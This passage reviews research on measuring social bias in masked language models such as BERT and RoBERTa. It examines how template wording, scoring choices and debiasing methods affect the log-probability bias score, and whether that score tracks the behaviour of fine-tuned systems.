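RoBERTa associates most traits with women when the template uses "is" and with men when it uses "was". The choice of model matters about as much, since the original wording gave about 80% on both lists for BERT in 2019. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that a single template does not reliably show how a model behaves. Some of the new wordings arguably change the meaning, since "is prone to being" suits faults better than virtues, but that objection is harder to make about a change of tense.

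The percentages for positive and negative traits stay within five points of each other in every row. If the wording mainly affected particular stereotypes, virtues and faults would have no reason to move together. They would if each wording shifted all the scores in the same direction, and each template's prior does shift the scores of all its single-token traits equally. LPBS might then be unreliable for telling whether "kind" leans male, but more reliable for telling whether it leans more male than "brave". Seshadri and colleagues report only the percentages, so their results do not show whether the traits stay in the same order when the wording changes.

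Templates cause similar problems for bias measures other than LPBS. Seshadri and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to judge sentiment and reworded the templates of an existing bias test. Of the 40 new wordings, 13 changed the result on whether the model favored men, women or neither. In another task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and "neutral" was always the right answer. Changing the template from active to passive changed the gap between female and male words in the share of neutral answers from −0.114 to 0.175. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, which compared bias metrics, also found that results from different templates disagreed.

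### Treating templates as a sample

If no single template is reliable, a researcher can use several and allow for the differences between them. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, do this with a linear mixed model. They keep Kurita's association score and model it as

$$a=\beta_0+\beta_1\,g+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{trait}}+\varepsilon$$

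where *a* is the association score of a group word in one sentence, *g* is the gender of that word and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The terms *u* and *v* are random effects, which are adjustments for each template and each trait word, treated as samples from a larger population. The bias score is *β*₁, the difference between male and female words after these adjustments. Shrestha and colleagues also report how much of the variation in association scores gender explains. If *β*₁ is not significant, or if gender explains less than 1% of the variation, they call the model unbiased.

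They also give more weight to sentences that are more natural, as measured by the model's pseudo-perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict each word from the others. "She is a considerate person" and "She is a concerned person" come from the same template, but their pseudo-perplexities for the large version of BERT are 1.8 and 13.8. Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, so the first counts almost eight times as much as the second.

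To test the method, they re-analyzed two earlier studies that used the association score. BEC-Pro covers three groups of professions, and a 2022 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček covers 104 gender-neutral nouns, such as "chef", "programmer" and "victim".

| Words | Original difference | Re-analysis | Variation explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated professions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
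| Female-dominated professions | −1.18 | −0.83 | 24% |
| Balanced professions | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 6% |

*Male minus female association scores in BERT.*

Every result went in the same direction as in the original studies. Shrestha and colleagues say that the sizes match as well, although the figure for female-dominated professions shrank by 30%. The last column shows how much of the variation gender explains, which the original studies did not report. Gender explains twice as much for the balanced professions as for the 104 nouns, even though the differences for the two groups are almost equal. The team did not repeat the experiments of Kurita and colleagues because it considered the data set too small. This is true of the WEAT word lists, but hardly of the 17,649 technology skills.

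The mixed model addresses only part of the problem that Seshadri and colleagues found. Its adjustment for each template shifts the scores of male and female words by the same amount, so it doesn't account for changes in the gap between them, like the one that occurred when "is" became "was". The model averages over these changes, and its significance tests may produce p-values that are too small.

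Shrestha and colleagues' own study of personality and character shows how large these differences can be. Two of their six templates were plain, such as "[group] is a [trait] person", and the other four included the word "personality". For words about empathy, the large version of BERT leaned male by 2.49 in the plain templates and by 0.07 in the others, with a combined result of 0.99. Across all nine groups of traits, the plain templates gave differences from 1.05 to 2.50, while the others detected no bias. The combined figure therefore depends on how many templates of each kind the researchers wrote. It also depends on the group words, since the result for empathy fell from 0.99 to 0.39 when the team cut their 94 pairs to seven common ones.

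The zero point also remains a problem. The large version of BERT leaned male on all nine groups of positive traits, and the large version of RoBERTa leaned female on all nine. For RoBERTa, Shrestha and colleagues then added the opposite of each trait and reversed the sign of its score, so that associating men with a fault counted in women's favor. The female lean almost disappeared for most groups of traits, falling from 1.00 to 0.08 for serenity. It should have remained if RoBERTa linked virtues to women and faults to men.

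Shrestha and colleagues explain this by the greater weight of the negative sentences, which RoBERTa rates as more natural. But weight alone cannot cancel a lean, so the negative sentences must also have leaned female, or hardly leaned at all. A flattering stereotype of women would not produce that pattern, but a prior that puts zero in the wrong place could. The mixed model cannot correct for that error, because every association score it analyzes already has the prior subtracted.

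## Whether the score agrees with other metrics and with downstream behaviour

The bias that LPBS finds in a pre-trained model might persist, fade or grow when developers train the model for a task. Kurita and colleagues' evidence that it persists was a correlation of 0.207 across the passages given to a single pronoun-resolution system. Some later researchers compared the scores of several models with the behaviour of systems built on them. Others altered a model to reduce its bias and checked whether the finished system became fairer.

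### Neutral templates that disagree

Before comparing metrics, Delobelle and colleagues tested whether supposedly neutral templates are interchangeable. They used eight SEAT frames, such as "This is the [word]", a ninth frame modelled on Kurita's, "The [word] is a [blank]", and two control sentences that mention an engineer and a nurse. From lists of 30 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male professions, they drew 20 random subsets, each with ten professions from each list. They calculated a SEAT score for every subset in every template. If the templates are neutral, the same subsets should look most biased in all of them, and the correlations between templates should be close to 1.

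Scores from different sentence templates often disagreed. "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. For "The [word] is a person" and "It is the [word]", the correlation was −0.48. These results use the vector of the marker that opens the input. Using the vector of the tested word instead raised the first correlation to 0.86, so part of the disagreement came from the choice of vector.

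This experiment tested vector-based scores, not LPBS. A second test is closer to LPBS because it compares the probabilities that BERT gives to words in the slot. It measures the relative entropy between each template *i* and the reference frame "This is the [word]":

$$D(P_i\,\|\,P_1)=\sum_w P_i(w)\log\frac{P_i(w)}{P_1(w)}$$

The result is in nats (natural-log units), and 0 means identical probabilities. For a list of gendered nouns such as "woman" and "uncle", the other seven SEAT frames were between 0.05 and 0.22 nats from the reference. The Kurita-style frame was 0.83 nats away, so its probabilities differed from the reference by a factor of about 2.3 on average.

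The control sentence about a nurse was closer to the reference, at 0.72, and the one about an engineer was at 1.49. Delobelle and colleagues write that all the neutral frames are closer than the controls, which is true for BERT's whole vocabulary but not for the Kurita-style frame when only gendered words are counted. That frame closely resembles the sentence from which LPBS takes its prior, so the choice of that sentence can considerably change the probabilities of gendered words. Relative entropy does not show whether the change favors men or women.

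### Correlations across five models

Delobelle and colleagues compared the metrics on five models: the standard and large versions of BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller distilled version of BERT. They chose three extrinsic metrics. BiasInBios measures how much better a classifier recognises people's professions from their biographies for one gender than for the other. WinoBias tests whether a system resolves pronouns equally well in sentences that follow stereotypes and in sentences that contradict them. Skew, measured on the same sentences, is the general preference for one gender.

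| Intrinsic metric | BiasInBios | WinoBias | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPBS | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.35 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| SEAT, vector of the opening marker | −0.74 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| SEAT, vector of the tested word | −0.80 | 0.23 | −0.47 |
| WEAT, vectors from the first four layers | −0.53 | 0.53 | −0.04 |

*Pearson correlations across five models.*

LPBS is the only intrinsic metric with a positive correlation in every column, and 0.72 would be impressive in a large sample. Five models are too few to support it. The usual test of a correlation *r* across *n* models calculates

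$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and with five models, *t* must exceed 3.18 for significance at the 5% level. This requires a correlation above about 0.88, and no figure in the table reaches it. The 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.98. The five models are also closely related, since four of them are versions of BERT.

Delobelle and colleagues describe the negative correlations with BiasInBios as expected, because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. This is puzzling, because a higher SEAT effect size also means more bias, so the correlation should be positive if the two metrics measured the same thing. The extrinsic metrics BiasInBios and WinoBias also had a correlation of only −0.05 with each other, so no intrinsic metric could closely predict both.

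The paper concludes that there is "no tangible evidence" of a relation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. That is a fair description of the results, but a study this small would usually miss even a fairly strong relation.

Delobelle and colleagues still recommend LPBS as one of several measures, but not as a predictor of what a system will do. They advise using an intrinsic metric that doesn't use vectors, such as LPBS or DisCo, which checks whether a model's top guesses for a blank change with the group. They include LPBS because it removes one source of variation, the choice of vector. They would add tests on the finished system and the version of SEAT that uses the tested word's vector, because that version seemed to track at least one extrinsic metric.

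### A reversed form of the score across 19 models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* used a larger sample of 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. One of its three intrinsic metrics reverses Kurita's association score by measuring how much a group word in a sentence such as "The [group] is [blank]" raises the probability of a pleasant or unpleasant trait word. By Bayes' rule, the two versions should give the same result if the model's predictions are consistent. The study then took the variance of the scores across groups, much as the CB score does, and correlated it with the variance of each extrinsic metric.

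| Extrinsic metric | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (Jigsaw) | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection (HateXplain) | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text (BOLD) | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
| Sentiment of generated text (BOLD) | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

*Correlations with the reversed association score.*

A positive correlation means that models with larger differences between groups on the intrinsic metric also have larger differences on the extrinsic one. Seven of the twelve correlations are negative. The study left seven models out of the tests of generated text because they write poorly, which leaves 12 models in those two rows. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in those rows and about 0.46 in the upper two. The only significant positive result is 0.73, for race in hate speech detection. The correlation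 for race was −0.37 on Jigsaw, a similar task in which the metric also counts harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags.

The study suggests that correlations are low partly because the metrics measure different things. The team tested this on CEAT, a version of WEAT that takes its sentences from Reddit. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. They did not try the same change on the association score, so better trait words might improve its results too.

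The extrinsic metrics were also unstable. Raising GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1, which makes its text more varied, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. A low correlation may therefore reflect noise in the extrinsic metric as much as a fault in the intrinsic one.

Researchers often cite an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), as evidence that bias scores like these are not linked to downstream behaviour. It tested static word vectors, the same kind as GloVe. These cannot fill in blanks, as LPBS requires, so the results do not apply directly to LPBS.

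*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) argues that how a model encodes words for different groups is often completely independent of whether a system performs equally well for users who belong to those groups. Many extrinsic metrics instead compare a system's performance on texts that mention different groups. A toxicity filter could treat sentences about women and men alike and still make more mistakes on comments that women write. A stronger correlation in the table above would not rule that out.

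### Lowering the score and testing the finished system

A correlation across models cannot show that one kind of bias causes another, because the models also differ in size, training text and other ways. A more direct test is to change one model's bias and see whether the finished system changes too. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that biases learned in pre-training cause harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa, with LPBS as the intrinsic metric.

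For two classification tasks, Steed and colleagues found that reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. They consider curating the fine-tuning data more promising. But pre-training still mattered, because simple changes to how often words occur together in that data had no effect on a pre-trained model.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on the large versions of BERT and ALBERT, with three methods of reducing gender bias. Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words. Sent-debias subtracts a "gender direction" from the vectors the model produces, without changing the model itself. The third trains the model on text with gendered words swapped.

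The table shows the results, including a reversed LPBS that predicts the trait word from the group word. The probe is a classifier trained to tell male from female words by their vectors, then used to predict the stereotypical gender of words such as "nurse" and "engineer". A score near 50% would mean that the probe detected no stereotype. The last column is the difference in recall between men and women when the finished system predicts professions from biographies.

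| Model | SEAT | LPBS | Reversed LPBS | Probe accuracy | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.886 | 78% | 0.135 |
| BERT, Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 1.180 | 62% | 0.140 |
| BERT, Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.322 | 76% | 0.132 |
| BERT, swapped text | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.351 | 75% | 0.132 |
| ALBERT, original | 1.715 | 0.870 | 0.446 | 83% | 0.138 |
| ALBERT, Context-debias | 0.244 | 1.343 | 0.346 | 63% | 0.137 |
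| ALBERT, Sent-debias | 1.717 | 0.187 | 0.111 | 82% | 0.145 |
| ALBERT, swapped text | 1.170 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 63% | 0.142 |

*SEAT figures are effect sizes. Lower is better in every column.*

On BERT, Context-debias appears very successful when measured with SEAT but unsuccessful when measured with LPBS. Sent-debias cuts LPBS by more than half but does not change the SEAT effect size, although the paper's text says SEAT gets worse. The methods partly explain these differences. Context-debias trains the model to place embeddings at right angles, where the cosine used in SEAT is zero, so it optimizes almost directly for a good SEAT score.

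Tokpo and colleagues make a related objection to using LPBS with Sent-debias, a combination used by Steed and colleagues. LPBS measures stereotypes in what the model has learned about the trait word by having it predict "he" or "she". Sent-debias does not change the model's internals, and in this test it ends up removing gender from the group words instead, so the score will be low whatever stereotypes remain. If so, Steed and colleagues may have tested a model whose score had fallen without any reduction in its bias, and an unchanged classifier would be unsurprising.

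Tokpo and colleagues propose the reversed LPBS as a possible remedy, but Sent-debias gets the lowest score on that version too. The probe results support their suspicion better. After Sent-debias, the probe still correctly predicted the stereotypical gender of 76% of the words for BERT and 82% for ALBERT, almost as many as before. Its average confidence fell close to zero, so Sent-debias had made the gender signal much weaker without removing it, and a classifier trained on these vectors could still detect it.

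The original and reversed versions of LPBS do not always agree. On ALBERT, Context-debias raised the original score from 0.870 to 1.343 and lowered the reversed score from 0.446 to 0.346, while training on swapped text lowered the original and raised the reversed. ALBERT's predictions in the two directions are evidently not consistent enough for the two versions to be equivalent under Bayes' rule.

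These figures may say less about Kurita's score than the name suggests, because Tokpo and colleagues changed the formula. They take the absolute value of each association score before subtracting:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\Big(|a(f_i,t)|-|a(m_i,t)|\Big)$$

Here *a* is the association score, *t* a trait word, and *f*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ a matching pair of female and male words. Taking the absolute value removes the difference between a trait word that makes a group word more likely and one that makes it less likely. For the female-dominated professions in BEC-Pro, BERT's mean association scores were 0.50 for female words and −0.68 for male words, a female lean of 1.18. With absolute values, the same means give −0.18, a slight male lean. If the team's code follows the published formula, a strong stereotype can look like a weak one or like its opposite.

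The results for the finished systems do not depend on this formula. The recall gap for BERT stayed between 0.132 and 0.140 while LPBS ranged from 0.409 to 1.650, and the margins of error were 0.02 to 0.03. For ALBERT, the version with the lowest LPBS had the largest gap. The team's second task, detecting toxic comments, showed no consistent improvement either.

Sent-debias did help on another measure, which is how much a model's prediction changes when the gendered words in a text are swapped. For BERT on biographies, the average change fell from 0.051 to 0.007. Training on swapped text produced an even lower LPBS than Sent-debias, but the average change was still 0.047, so a low LPBS did not guarantee a similar improvement.

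Swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data was about as effective on this measure, with a change of 0.008, and it also reduced the recall gap from 0.135 to 0.122. The reduction in the recall gap is within the margin of error on this task, but the gap also shrank on the other task and for ALBERT. Tokpo and colleagues recommend changing both the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning data.

### Word probabilities and textual entailment

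Two metrics can give different results because they test different stereotypes. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) ruled out this cause in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* by testing the same stereotypes in two ways. They started from WinoQueer, a set of sentence pairs based on stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported encountering in a survey. The original test scores the pairs with the CrowS-Pairs rule, not with LPBS.

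The second test turns the material into an entailment task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, given "James is queer", it judges whether "James is a danger to children" follows. The right answer is always "neutral", because the first sentence gives no information about the second. The simplest of the eight scoring rules counts how often the model gives "follows" a higher probability for the LGBTQ+ identity than for a majority identity such as "heterosexual". On both tests, a score of 50 indicates no bias.

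They compared three versions of each of nine models: the original, one trained further on news about the community, and one trained further on tweets from its members.

| Model | Word probabilities: original | News | Tweets | Entailment: original | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, ignoring capitals | 74.49 | 45.71 | 41.05 | 62.53 | 51.27 | 51.43 |
| BERT large, with capitals | 70.69 | 58.52 | 56.94 | 63.22 | 79.50 | 70.68 |
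| GPT-2 Medium | 55.83 | 44.29 | 38.73 | 59.93 | 60.52 | 72.39 |

For the first of these models, both tests showed less bias after further training. For the other two, the word-probability scores fell while the entailment scores rose. Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, the best of the eight entailment rules shared only 33% of its variance with the word-probability score. Felkner and colleagues conclude that the two tests do not seem to measure the same behaviour.

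This does not show that entailment is the better test, because its eight scoring rules also mostly disagreed with one another. Only five of the 28 possible pairs shared more than half their variance. The simplest rule ignores how high a probability the model gives the stereotype. It counts a model as biased for giving "follows" a probability of 2% for one identity and 1% for the other, even if the model would answer "neutral" both times.

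The word-probability test responded more to attempts to reduce bias, while the entailment test more often revealed particular stereotypes that the extra training had missed, such as those about drug use or being unnatural. Both tests depended on the wording of the majority identity, such as "cis" or "cisgender". The paper's abstract describes the entailment test as more sensitive to this wording, but its detailed analysis finds that the word-probability test is. Felkner and colleagues consider neither test better in all cases and recommend using both, together with tests of the finished system.
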